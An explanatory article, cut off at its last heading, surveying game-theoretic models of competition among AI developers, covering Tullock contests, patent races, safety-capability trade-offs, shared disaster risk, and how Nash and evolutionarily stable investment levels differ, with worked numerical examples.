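# How much competing AI developers invest in capability and safety: Nash and evolutionary models of the race

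## What competing AI developers invest in, and for what prize

Game-theoretic models of the AI race treat AI development as a contest in which a few developers invest resources to win a prize. Each developer's prospects depend on how much the others invest, and any of them may do less safety work to move faster. Economists and computer scientists use these models to work out how much competing developers would invest in making AI more capable, how much they would invest in making it safe, and what would change those amounts.

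Models of the AI race build on older work in economics. In 1980 Gordon Tullock modelled people who spend money to win a favour or privilege (a "rent"), and his formula for their chances became widely used in contest theory. Around the same time, other economists modelled firms racing to develop a new technology. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, applied this approach to teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and more models have followed steadily since. The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The difficulty, according to Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down.

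### Players and prizes

The players are usually companies and sometimes states. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two AI races under way, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, takes the United States and China as his players, while Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, consider businesses, nations and regions. The mathematics is almost the same in each case, because a player is just a single decision-maker with a payoff, so "developer" refers to all of them here. But the models then treat a company with a divided board, or a government that must first persuade its own companies, as a single decision-maker with clear goals.

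In the simplest case, the winner receives a prize, V, and the others receive nothing. Most models of the AI race are less extreme. Armstrong and his co-authors give a team 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if a disaster happens, and 1 − e if another team succeeds first. They call e "enmity". When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competing countries, has the same structure, with the loser of a safe race receiving 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The players are therefore racing for the gap between winning and losing, which may be much smaller than the value of AI itself. For example, a team with an enmity of 0.1 still receives 0.9 if another team succeeds first.

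In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), one lab wins a commercial prize, and every lab, winner or not, keeps the value of its own enterprise unless a catastrophe occurs. Both are measured in money. The baseline has three labs and a prize worth three times one lab's enterprise value, so the contested prize is half of everything the labs have at stake.

Developers can also win prizes before the race ends. Han and co-authors split the race into rounds, with a small benefit for whoever finishes a round first and a large one for whoever finishes the last round. In their main example, these benefits are 4 and 10,000. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line. Its two firms earn profit continuously, and each earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. This looks closer to how AI companies earn money now, but it means that V can't be a single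 sum, and that firms race for a lead in the market.

### Capability and safety

Investment, x, is any costly resource a developer puts into the race. In models of AI races, this is mostly *compute*: chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Investing in capability produces stronger systems, which improve a developer's odds of winning, while investing in safety makes a disaster less likely. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes the choice between the two as a safety-performance trade-off. Nearly every model contains this trade-off, but modellers build it in different ways, which affects what a developer can do about it.

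Safety may simply cost money. In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers buy as much compute as they like at a given price and divide it between performance and safety. Writing X_p for the compute spent on performance and X_s for the compute spent on safety, they have

performance = B · X_p^β

safety = A · X_s^α · performance^(−θ)

A and B are productivity constants, and the exponents α and β determine how strongly safety and performance respond to extra compute. With β = 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. The term θ measures how much higher performance reduces safety. If θ = 1, doubling performance halves the safety a developer gets from the same safety compute, since the stronger system is harder to make safe. A negative θ would mean that performance helps safety. The paper mentions self-driving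 cars as a case where the trade-off may be slight or absent, because hardly anyone would buy one that was not both capable and safe.

Safety may also take time. In Han and co-authors' model, a careful developer bears a cost in every round and also advances more slowly. The speed advantage, s, is how many times faster an unsafe developer advances. At s = 1.5, a careful developer finishes a race of 100 steps in 100 rounds, and a careless one in about 67. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms spend nothing on safety. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fixed speed, slower than the fastest possible development, and firms can only decide whether to wait for it. In Armstrong and co-authors' model, a team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6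 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4.

Some models instead give safety a share of a fixed budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so spending more on one leaves less for the other. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work.) Gan's labs also divide a fixed budget, but they must serve customers from it too. In his scenario, a lab running at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. These figures are assumptions for a worked example, not measurements of any real lab. He holds the safety share at 5 percent when the labs compete, so a lab that speeds up takes the compute from its customers. Safety still suffers, because a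 faster lab reaches each level of capability with fewer months of safety research behind it.

A developer that can increase its total spending may become safer without slowing down, if it is rich enough. A developer with a fixed budget has to take the extra safety spending from something else, and it must slow down if the budget covers only speed and safety. Gan's labs also serve customers, so they could take the resources from that instead. Gan notes that a lab free to choose its safety share would do so, because serving customers adds nothing to its payoff in his model.

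### From investment to the chance of winning

A *contest success function* turns everybody's investments into each developer's chance of winning. Tullock's version gives developer i the chance

x_i^r / Σ x_j^r

that is, its own investment raised to the power r, divided by the sum of all the investments raised to the same power. Suppose two developers invest 30 and 10, and r = 1. The larger investor wins with a chance of 30/40, or 75 percent, and the smaller one with 25 percent. The exponent r measures *decisiveness*, meaning how much a lead in investment improves the odds. With r = 2 the same investments give 900/1,000, or 90 percent, against 10. With r = 0.5 the leader's chance falls to about 63 percent. At r = 0 the contest is a lottery that ignores investment, and as r grows very large the biggest spender wins almost for certain.

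Jensen and co-authors use the formula with r = 1, but they enter performance rather than compute. Since performance grows with the square root of compute when β = 0.5, two equally productive developers with 30 and 10 units of performance compute would have chances of winning of about 63 and 37 percent. A contest that looks moderately decisive when measured by capability can therefore be much less decisive when measured by spending.

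Under Tullock's rule, only the ratio of investments matters, so investments of 300 and 100 give the same 75 and 25 percent chances of winning as any other 3-to-1 split. Gan prefers a logit rule, which depends on absolute differences. In his model, labs compete on arrival date, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by the same factor. In his calibration, a one-year lead multiplies those odds by 2.5.

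Some modellers read the formula as each player's share of the prize instead of the chance of winning all of it. Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) pay out shares in their experiment in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, because this makes it easier for people to see how their choices affect their results. The two readings lead to the same predictions for players who care only about the average outcome, but they might not for an AI company that would go bankrupt if it lost.

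A developer's expected profit is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its investment. If the prize in the example is worth 100, the developer that invests 30 can expect 75 − 30 = 45, and its rival, which invests 10, can expect 25 − 10 = 15. Together they invest 40, so economists say that the contest *dissipates* 40 percent of the prize. If each invested 60, the total would be 120, which is *overdissipation* because the contestants together invest more than the prize is worth. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, points out that when the number of contestants is random, total investment can turn out to exceed the prize even if it was not expected to. The claim that it exceeds the prize in expectation, before the number of contestants is known, is much stronger.

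### Earning more, or earning more than the others

To predict what developers will invest, a modeller needs some idea of when their investments settle down, and two are in use.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no developer can raise its own payoff by changing only its own choice. The concept suits developers who work out what the others will do and choose the response with the highest payoff.

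Evolutionary stability is an idea from biology that doesn't require anyone to calculate their best choice. Suppose everyone in a population behaves the same way and one member tries something else. If the deviator earns more than the others, its behaviour will spread, because the others copy it or because the worst performers drop out and newcomers take their places. A choice is a *finite-population evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, when no single deviator can earn more than the others. In business, selection works through bankruptcy, imitation, and investors who move their money to whoever is in front. Duffy and co-authors recall that Milton Friedman used natural selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise their expected returns: firms that did not would disappear. If he was right for every market, evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium would always predict the same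 behaviour.

With few competitors, a developer can lower its own expected profit and still move ahead of its rivals. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1, and each invests 25. Each wins half the time and expects a profit of 50 − 25 = 25. Neither can expect more by changing its investment alone (the next section shows why). If one raises its investment to 35, its chance of winning rises to 35/60, about 58.3 percent, but its expected profit falls to 23.3. The other developer, still investing 25, now wins only 41.7 percent of the time and expects 16.7. The first developer's expected profit has fallen by 1.7 and its rival's by 8.3, which leaves the first 6.7 ahead. The change is a mistake for a developer that cares only about its own profit, but it helps if survival depends on *relative payoff*, a developer's own payoff minus the average of its rivals'.

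Biologists call such behaviour spite. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) describes it as accepting a loss to make a direct competitor lose even more. Spite in this sense does not require malice. A company that overspends because its founders are overconfident has the same effect on its rival, and would survive for the same reason.

Taking a loss to hurt rivals works only when there are few of them. With a single rival, all the damage falls on the one competitor with whom the deviator is compared. If the damage is spread over a thousand rivals, each loses very little, while the deviator still bears its own loss in full. It therefore also matters whether the developers in one race are the whole population. Contest theorists often assume that they are, so that the contest size n equals the population size Z. Han and co-authors instead let developers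 race in pairs drawn from a population of Z = 100, where hurting one opponent barely changes a developer's standing against the other 98.

### Who pays for a disaster

In the models so far, the worst outcome for a developer is to invest and lose. Models of AI races add the possibility that careless development causes an accident, and they differ in whom it harms.

Under *private risk*, only the careless developer suffers the loss. A faulty product that ruins its maker would be an example. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose in every round between safe and unsafe development. Each unsafe choice raises a company's chance of a setback, and a random draw at the end of the race decides whether the setback happens. If it does, the company loses everything it has earned, including any prize, while its rival keeps its own earnings. Han and co-authors let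 the risk grow in proportion to how often a developer skips safety. If a developer who always skips it has a setback probability q of 60 percent, one who skips it half the time has 30 percent.

Under *shared risk*, a disaster destroys everyone's payoff, whoever caused it. The usual example is loss of control over a very capable AI. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, it permanently ends both firms' profits. A careless developer therefore keeps the whole benefit of its speed but bears only part of the danger, and other developers cannot protect themselves from that danger by being careful.

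Even when developers share the risk of a disaster, a modeller must decide whose carelessness can cause one. Jensen and co-authors consider two cases, one in which any developer can cause a disaster and one in which only the winner can. Suppose that each of two developers has a 90 percent chance of not causing a disaster, and that the risks are independent. If either can cause one, the chance of avoiding disaster is 81 percent. If only the winner can, the chance is 90 percent, and a developer's shortcuts endanger others only if it wins. In their model, a disaster also harms developers beyond the loss of the prize. Fudenberg and Koh leave out this additional harm, but they note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they took society's losses into account.

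### Where the models part

Much of the disagreement between models comes from different assumptions about what drives developers. Developers may maximise their own profit, survive by outperforming rivals, or copy whoever has recently done well. When there are only a few developers, these motives can lead to different levels of spending, and it is unclear which describes a company that must satisfy its investors this year to survive into the next.

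Models also differ in how many developers there are and whether others can join. Fudenberg and Koh have two firms, and Gan's baseline has three labs. Jensen and co-authors allow any number of developers but let nobody enter or leave. In *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018) assume that each potential contestant joins with some entry probability, p. This probability is either fixed by assumption or, where joining has an entry cost, c, can be chosen by the contestant. A developer must then decide how much to invest without knowing how many rivals it will face.

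Besides choosing between private and shared risk, a modeller has to decide how the number of developers affects the danger. A fourth lab might add its own full risk to that of the other three, or total risk might stay the same, with each lab contributing a smaller share. Gan assumes a fixed total in his baseline and also works out the case in which each new lab adds risk.

The models also differ in what each developer can observe about the others. In Tullock's contest, everyone chooses at the same time, without seeing the others' choices. Armstrong and co-authors compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Han and co-authors include a developer that starts out safe and then copies its opponent's previous move, which requires observing that move. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other at any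 moment. In one version of their model, each firm sees the other's capabilities only after a delay, as happens when a company uses a new system internally for months before releasing it.

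## Investment when each developer maximises its own profit

Contest theorists usually start from Nash equilibrium, which suits AI development better than it suits many markets. There are only a few serious developers, and each knows who the others are. Listed companies have to publish what they spend, so rivals can roughly follow one another's investment. A developer that expects to lose money can also choose to spend nothing, which limits the developers' total spending.

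To calculate the equilibrium, developers have to correctly judge the prize, the effect of investment on their odds and their rivals' plans. Even with a computer, the equilibrium may be hard to find. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests*, show that when very many unequal contestants have an r between 1 and 2, determining whether an equilibrium in definite amounts exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method. They have Bitcoin miners in mind, who may number in the hundreds of thousands. With a few developers the calculation is manageable, and they may not need to do it if they can reach the equilibrium by adjusting to each other.

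### The equilibrium in Tullock's contest

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1. If one invests x and the other y, the first expects a profit of 100 · x/(x + y) − x. Investing one more unit raises its expected winnings by about 100 · y/(x + y)², which increases its profit if the amount is more than 1. If both invest 10, an extra unit brings in about 2.5, so each wants to invest more. If both invest 40, it brings in about 0.63, so each wants to cut back. At 25 each, the marginal return is exactly 1, and neither can gain by changing its investment alone.

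A developer's best reply to any y is √(100y) − y, found by setting the extra winnings equal to 1. If one developer starts at 10, its rival's best reply is 21.6, the best reply to that is 24.9, and the next is 25.0 to one decimal place. In this example, the developers reach the equilibrium in three steps by each responding to the other's last investment.

A developer's best reply rises with its rival's investment, y, until y reaches 25, and then falls. Against a rival that invests 64, a developer does best to invest 16, and against one that invests 100, it does best to stay out. A developer could therefore make its rival invest less or stay out by committing to heavy spending first, if the rival believed the commitment. In Tullock's contest, no developer can commit first because they all choose at the same time.

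The same reasoning works for any n and r. Developer i's expected profit is V · x_i^r / Σx_j^r − x_i, and it is highest where one more unit of investment brings in exactly one unit:

V · r · x_i^(r−1) · (Σ_{j≠i} x_j^r) / (Σ_j x_j^r)² = 1

If the developers are alike and all invest x, the sum over i's rivals is (n − 1)x^r and the sum over everyone is n · x^r. The left side then shrinks to V · r(n − 1)/(n² · x), which gives

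x = r(n − 1)V/n²

total investment = r(n − 1)V/n

For V = 100 and r = 1, the results are:

| Developers (n) | Investment of each | Total investment | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As more developers join, each invests less, but total investment rises. The third developer raises the total by 16.7, while the fifth through tenth together raise it by only 15. Each developer's profit falls much faster than its investment, so even a small entry cost would keep some developers out (a later section covers entry).

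Investment is also proportional to r. In the square-root example of Jensen and co-authors, a contest with r = 1 in capability has r = 0.5 in spending. Leaving safety spending aside, two equal developers would then invest 12.5 each instead of 25. In the model, the same prize and number of developers can therefore lead to quite different spending levels depending on r, which is hard to measure in a race that happens only once.

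### Why total investment stays within the prize

The totals in the table approach 100 but never reach it. A developer that invests nothing cannot lose money, so in equilibrium no developer expects a loss, and their expected profits add up to zero or more. Exactly one developer wins the prize, so those profits also add up to V minus total expected investment. Total expected investment therefore cannot be greater than V.

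Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, prove this for two contestants and every positive r. They note that the proof requires only that the chances of winning lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so it doesn't depend on Tullock's formula. If losers also receive something, the ceiling is the difference between the payoffs from winning and losing.

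The ceiling on total investment depends on developers judging their chances correctly. According to *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Sekeris, 2025), contestants who overestimate the effect of their own effort can together invest more than the prize is worth. Suppose each of five developers believes its own investment is four times as effective as it is, but judges its rivals' investment correctly. With V = 100 and r = 1, each invests 25 and believes it will win half the time. Total investment is then 125. Each developer actually wins a fifth of the time, so it loses 5 on average.

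Overconfidence can also lower spending. Two developers with the same mistaken belief would invest 16 each, compared with 25 each for a realistic pair, because each thinks it is far enough ahead to spend less. Sekeris finds more generally that greater overconfidence lowers investment when overconfidence is already high relative to the number of players, and raises investment when it is low. Greater overconfidence also draws in more entrants.

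The ceiling on spending also assumes that a developer can stop investing, and one that has signed ten-year contracts for data centres cannot cut its spending to zero. If it foresaw this when it signed, the ceiling still holds for its original plan, which included the contracts. If it didn't, it may end up spending more than the prize turns out to be worth.

### When a small lead decides the race

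Each developer's expected profit in the symmetric equilibrium is (V/n) · (1 − r(n − 1)/n), which is negative if r is greater than n/(n − 1). This limit is 2 for two developers, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten. Above this limit, the value that the formula gives for x is no longer an equilibrium.

With two developers and r = 3, the formula gives 75 each, or 150 in total. Each would win half the time and lose 25 on average, so each would rather invest nothing. But if one invests nothing, the other can win with a tiny investment, and the first would then do better by investing slightly more than that. No single amount is stable when both choose it. Tullock took totals above the prize seriously as a possible source of waste, and Baye and colleagues later answered the open question of what contestants would do.

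The solution is a *mixed strategy*, in which each contestant picks its investment at random, with probabilities such that neither can do better by choosing differently. In one example, the prize is worth 3, r = 3, and contestants can invest only whole units. In equilibrium, each invests 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. Total investment averages about 2.57, or 86 percent of the prize. In about 18 percent of races, however, both invest 2, so together they spend 4 on a prize worth 3.

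In the symmetric equilibria, average total investment approaches the full prize as the units of investment become finer, and equals it when contestants can invest any amount. In a 1989 experiment, Millner and Pratt took the theoretical prediction for r = 3 to be 150 percent of the prize and found that their subjects spent only 84 percent. Baye and colleagues calculate that the correct prediction was between 97.5 and 100 percent, so the subjects were much closer to equilibrium than they had appeared.

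As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which the biggest investor always wins and everyone pays what they invested. With two developers and a prize of 100, each picks an amount at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. An investment of 30 then wins 30 percent of the time, so it returns 30 on average and breaks even, as does every other amount up to 100. Each developer invests 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize, and neither expects a profit.

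Total investment will be greater than 100 in half of these races. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* shows that this share falls only from 50 to 44 percent as the number of players grows from two towards infinity. So if AI developers spend more than the prize in one race, that doesn't show that they miscalculated. Repeated overspending would be better evidence.

Highly decisive races can also leave some developers out. With three equal developers and r = 1.8, there is no equilibrium in which all three invest the same definite amount, but there is one in which two invest 45 each and the third invests nothing. The two active developers each expect a profit of 5, and the third would lose money at any positive investment. *The all-pay-auction with complete information* (1996), by the same three economists, shows that all-pay auctions with more than two equal players also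 have infinitely many equilibria in which those players behave differently. The theory therefore limits the developers' total spending but does not determine which of them will spend it.

Contestants can also spend as much in total as the prize is worth without choosing their investment at random. In *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026), players pay for each attempt to produce something good, and the player with the best accepted result wins. The paper compares this to AI laboratories trying out model architectures, but notes that a laboratory's prize depends on how good its result is and that several laboratories can profit. Suppose each attempt costs 1, the prize is 100, and attempts are unlimited. Two players each keep trying until they get a result in the top 2 percent, which takes 50 attempts on average. Four players each stop at a result in the top 4 percent, which takes 25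 attempts on average. In both cases, the players' average total spending is 100, the value of the prize. Players keep some profit when the number of attempts is limited, as it might be for a laboratory that can afford only a few large training runs.

### Unequal developers and races in stages

The equilibrium so far assumes that the prize is worth the same to everyone. For r = 1, Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, restate an older result that covers unequal values. If the prize is worth v_i to developer i and m developers are active, then

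total investment T = (m − 1) / Σ(1/v_i)

x_i = T · (1 − T/v_i)

where the sum runs over the active developers. A developer stays out if the prize is worth less to it than the total the others invest. Against a total of 50, a first unit of investment buys roughly a 1-in-50 chance, which isn't worth buying if the prize is worth only 40.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to two developers and 60 to a third. The first two invest 24.8 each. The third invests 5.0, wins 9 percent of the time and expects a profit of only 0.5. If the prize's value to the third developer falls to 40, it drops out and the others invest 25 each, as they would in a two-developer race. Higher costs have the same effect, because a developer that pays twice as much for compute buys as much of it as one that values the prize half as much. Weaker developers may therefore leave the race without any accident or bankruptcy, because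 the leaders' spending has made even a small investment unprofitable.

Inequality also reduces spending by the developers that remain. If the prize is worth 100 to one developer and 50 to its only rival, they invest 22.2 and 11.1, or 33.3 in total. Two developers who both value it at 100 would invest 50 in total. The drop is larger in an all-pay auction, where total investment averages 37.5 for the unequal pair and 100 for the equal pair. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* notes that a player who values the prize more than all the others is the only one with a positive expected payoff. With values of 100 and 50, the stronger developer can expect a profit of 50.

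Equal developers can become unequal during a race. Suppose a prize of 100 goes to whoever first wins two of three stages, each with r = 1. Each developer invests 16.4 in the first stage. The loser of that stage now needs two wins in a row, so it invests only 4.7 in the second stage, which lets the leader invest just 14.1. If the laggard wins the second stage, the two are level and each invests 25 in the last. Total investment averages 64, more than the 50 of a single-stage race but well below the prize.

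Economists call the laggard's retreat the *discouragement effect*. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove for a broad class of staged contests that total expected investment stays below the value of the prize, even if the contest could go on for ever. In a tug-of-war, where a player must get a set number of wins ahead, a gap between investment and the prize remains however large that number becomes. The gap almost disappears if players can easily lose their leads, for example when the winner needs a long run of consecutive victories, or when chance events may return the contest to its starting point. Deng and colleagues apply this to competition over emerging technologies. If early successes in AI give a lasting advantage, profit-maximising developers should spend much less than the prize is worth, but if each new technique can wipe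 out the leader's advantage, they may spend nearly as much as it is worth.

### Investment that speeds up discovery

Tullock's contest has no clock. Economists who studied patent races added one by assuming that investment buys a rate of discovery, h(x). A firm with a rate of 0.25 a year has roughly a 2 percent chance of success in any month and would wait four years on average. The rates of independent firms add up, so two such firms would produce a first discovery after two years on average. Firm i makes the first discovery with probability h(x_i)/Σh. If firms discount later payoffs at a rate δ, and V is the value of the prize at the moment of discovery, the expected profit is

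V · h(x_i) / (δ + Σh) − x_i

With δ = 0 and h(x) = x^r, this is exactly Tullock's contest. A 2003 paper by Baye and Hoppe sets out when patent races and Tullock contests are strategically equivalent. The two kinds of model therefore share much of their mathematics, but a patent-race model also shows when the discovery will arrive and requires the modeller to specify when firms pay.

In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm makes a single investment, x, at the start. Loury finds that each firm invests less as the number of firms rises from two upwards, because a new rival lowers the firm's chance of winning but not the cost of working faster. The first discovery still comes sooner, because more firms are looking for it.

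Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed the timing of payment. Their firms pay a fixed cost F to start and then spend x per year until someone makes the discovery. A firm's expected profit becomes

(V · h(x_i) − x_i) / (δ + Σh) − F

Adding rivals now raises each firm's rate of spending. A firm that wins gains V but gives up its place in a race that it might have won later. The firm raises its spending until h′(x) · (V − Π) = 1, where h′(x) is the extra rate of discovery from one more unit of spending and Π is the value of the firm's place in the race once it has paid F. More rivals lower Π, so the firm gives up less by winning and has more reason to finish quickly.

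To see how far apart the two results are, let V = 100, δ = 10 percent a year, and h(x) = 0.05 · √x. An investment of 16 then gives a discovery rate of 0.2 a year.

| Firms | Loury: investment per firm, paid at the start | Loury: years to first discovery | Lee and Wilde: spending per firm per year | Lee and Wilde: years to first discovery | Lee and Wilde: average total per firm, without F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
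| 2 | 11.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

The table is best read down each column, since x is a single payment in Loury's model and a yearly one in Lee and Wilde's. With more rivals, each firm invests less in Loury's model and spends more per year in Lee and Wilde's. But Lee and Wilde's firms also spend for a shorter time, and in this example each firm's average total spending over the race falls, as the last column shows. The two models therefore disagree less than they seem to, and anyone testing them against company accounts has to distinguish annual budgets from total spending.

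AI developers pay both upfront and over time. They build data centres before they know what the chips will produce, which is close to Loury's assumption. They also pay for staff and electricity year by year and could cut these costs if a rival won, as in Lee and Wilde's model. A new competitor might therefore make an established developer hire faster but plan fewer data centres. Neither model allows a firm to change its pace during the race. Reinganum's survey *The Timing of Innovation* (1989) also covers a more general model from 1982 in which firms vary their investment over time and respond to one another.

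### Too much investment by too many firms

Loury identifies two kinds of waste in a patent race. The first is duplicated work. A firm that invests more lowers every rival's chance of winning, but it ignores this loss because its rivals bear it. In the worked example, two firms in Loury's model invest 11.9 each. If they chose a common amount to maximise their joint profit, they would invest 5.3 each and wait longer for the discovery.

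The other waste comes from too many firms entering. If each unit of investment adds less than the one before, as with the square-root function above, every firm makes some profit however many there are, so new ones keep joining without limit. It seems more realistic that a laboratory achieves little until it reaches a certain size. In that case, returns increase at first, and firms join only until expected profit falls to zero. At that point every firm is smaller than the size at which money buys the most progress, so fewer, larger firms could produce discoveries at the same rate for less money.

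Lee and Wilde traced two of Loury's conclusions to his treatment of costs, but excessive entry was not one of them. Ozdenoren and Erkurt reach a similar view using a different model. In their contest with unlimited attempts, a planner who could choose both the prize and the number of players would always choose two players. When attempts are limited and a few results are far better than the rest, the planner may want more players, because each one adds another chance of an exceptional result.

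Loury's comparison assumes that the discovery is worth as much to society as to the firm that wins. In the two-firm example, where the discovery is worth 100 to the winner, investing 11.9 each is too much if the discovery is worth less than about 272 to society. If cures for diseases or cheaper goods raised its value above that, the firms would be investing too little. A danger that the winner does not pay for would reduce the discovery's value to society, and so reduce the amount the firms ought to invest.

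## Investment when survival depends on doing better than rivals

A profit-maximising developer cares about its rivals only because their investment affects its own chances. But other people may judge it by comparison with those rivals. Investors with money for one AI company compare several, engineers with two job offers ask which company's shares will be worth more, and managers of a struggling laboratory study what the leading one does. If investors and staff go to whichever developer has done best, and other developers copy it, a developer can earn a reasonable profit and still shrink because its rivals earned more.

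Armen Alchian made a similar argument about firms in general in 1950. As Gu and colleagues describe his idea, the economy adopts or drops ways of behaving according to their relative success. Friedman had argued that this selection favours firms that maximise profit. Mark Schaffer examined that claim in papers of 1988 and 1989, the second titled *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* Selection may not favour such firms when there are only a few competitors.

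### Schaffer's condition

Biologists first defined evolutionary stability for populations so large that one member has no effect on the rest. Schaffer adapted the definition to small populations, where the smallest possible group of deviators is a single one. Suppose n developers all invest x, and one of them switches to y. If Π(own investment; rivals' investments) is a developer's expected profit, then x is evolutionarily stable when, for every y,

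Π(y; x, x, …, x) ≤ Π(x; y, x, …, x)

The left side is the deviator's profit. The right side is the profit of a developer that kept to x and now has the deviator among its rivals. A test for Nash equilibrium compares the same left side with Π(x; x, x, …, x), the deviator's profit before it switched.

In Tullock's contest, the deviator's lead over each rival is

V · (y^r − x^r) / (y^r + (n − 1)x^r) − (y − x)

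The lead is zero when y = x. For x to be stable, no other y may give a positive lead, so the lead must be at its highest when y = x. At that point, one more unit of investment raises the first term by rV/(nx) and costs 1. Setting the two equal gives

x = rV/n

total investment = rV

With n developers, the evolutionarily stable investment is n/(n − 1) times the Nash investment, so it is twice as high with two developers, 1.5 times as high with three and 1.11 times as high with ten. *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) applied Schaffer's concept of evolutionary stability to Tullock's contest. *On evolutionarily stable behavior in contests* (Leininger, 2003) showed that the evolutionarily stable investment in a contest always differs from the Nash investment.

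When selection determines developers' behaviour, their total investment is rV, regardless of how many there are. For example, if V = 100 and r = 1, a merger that turns three equal developers into two reduces total investment from 66.7 to 50 when they maximise profit. Under selection, the total stays at 100, so each developer's investment rises from 33.3 to 50.

### Spite in a race of three

With three developers, V = 100 and r = 1, the Nash investment is 22.2 and the evolutionarily stable investment is 33.3. The table shows what happens as developers switch from 22.2 to 33.3.

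| Developers investing 33.3 | Profit of each developer investing 33.3 | Profit of each developer investing 22.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 11.1 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0 | – |

When the first developer switches to the higher investment, its profit falls from 11.1 to 9.5, but its rivals' profits fall to 6.3, leaving it 3.2 ahead of each. If a rival then switches, that rival's profit falls from 6.3 to 4.2, but it now earns as much as the first. When the third developer switches, all three profits fall to zero. Every switch lowers the profit of the developer that makes it, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, where each player would gain by switching. The higher investment spreads only because developers that make it always earn more than those that don't.

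At first, spite hurts a developer much less than it hurts its rivals. Investing one unit more than 22.2 lowers the developer's own payoff by about 0.01 and each rival's by 0.49. The developer's loss from each further unit grows as it invests more, and beyond 33.3 it is larger than each rival's loss. If two developers invest 33.3 and the third invests 45, the third loses 4.7 while the others lose 3.5 each.

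In the last row of the table, where all three developers invest 33.3, a profit-maximiser would do best to cut its investment to 15. If its rivals stay at 33.3, it then earns a profit of 3.4. But they earn 7.5 each, so anyone judging the three by their profits would conclude that cutting back was a mistake.

If two developers returned to 22.2 together, each would earn 6.3 instead of nothing, but the third would earn 9.5. Each would trail the third by 3.2, compared with 1.4 for a developer that cut back alone. Leininger (2004), in *Fending off One Means Fending off All*, proves that in Tullock contests generally, if a single deviator can't get ahead, no number of developers making the same deviation can. This is because extra investment brings in more when others invest less. In this example, an agreement between two developers to spend less would therefore raise all three developers' profits,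 and the developer outside the agreement would gain the most.

### Spending more than the prize is worth

When r is greater than 1, total investment, rV, is greater than the prize. With three developers, r = 1.5 and a prize of 100, each developer invests 50, for a total of 150. Each wins a third of the time and loses 16.7 on average. Profit-maximisers in the same contest would invest 33.3 each and break even on average.

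A developer could save 16.7 by dropping out, so such spending can't occur in a Nash equilibrium. But its two rivals would then each win half the time and also break even. The developer that dropped out would have more money than before but no advantage over its rivals, so they would have no reason to copy it.

This example is a borderline case. With r = 1.4, each developer invests 46.7. If one dropped out, the other two would earn 3.3 each, so it would fall behind them. With r = 1.8, each would invest 60, and if one dropped out, the other two would lose 10 each. Dropping out would put it ahead, so no definite amount is stable. The limit on r, n/(n − 1), is the same as for Nash equilibrium.

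Above the limit, developers choose their investment at random, as in Nash equilibrium, but invest more. Leininger finds that in an all-pay auction with three developers, the stable behaviour is to invest between 0 and 150, with an average of 50. Total investment again averages 150. A developer that invests more than 100 in this race loses money even if it wins.

How likely r is to exceed 1 in AI depends on how much spending improves performance and how much better performance raises the chance of winning. If performance grows with the square root of compute, as in the earlier example from Jensen and co-authors, an r of 1.5 in spending requires an r of 3 in performance. A developer with twice its only rival's performance would then win 89 percent of the time. Spending above the prize therefore requires either that small technical leads be very valuable or that performance respond more strongly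 to spending.

### Rivals in the race and competitors elsewhere

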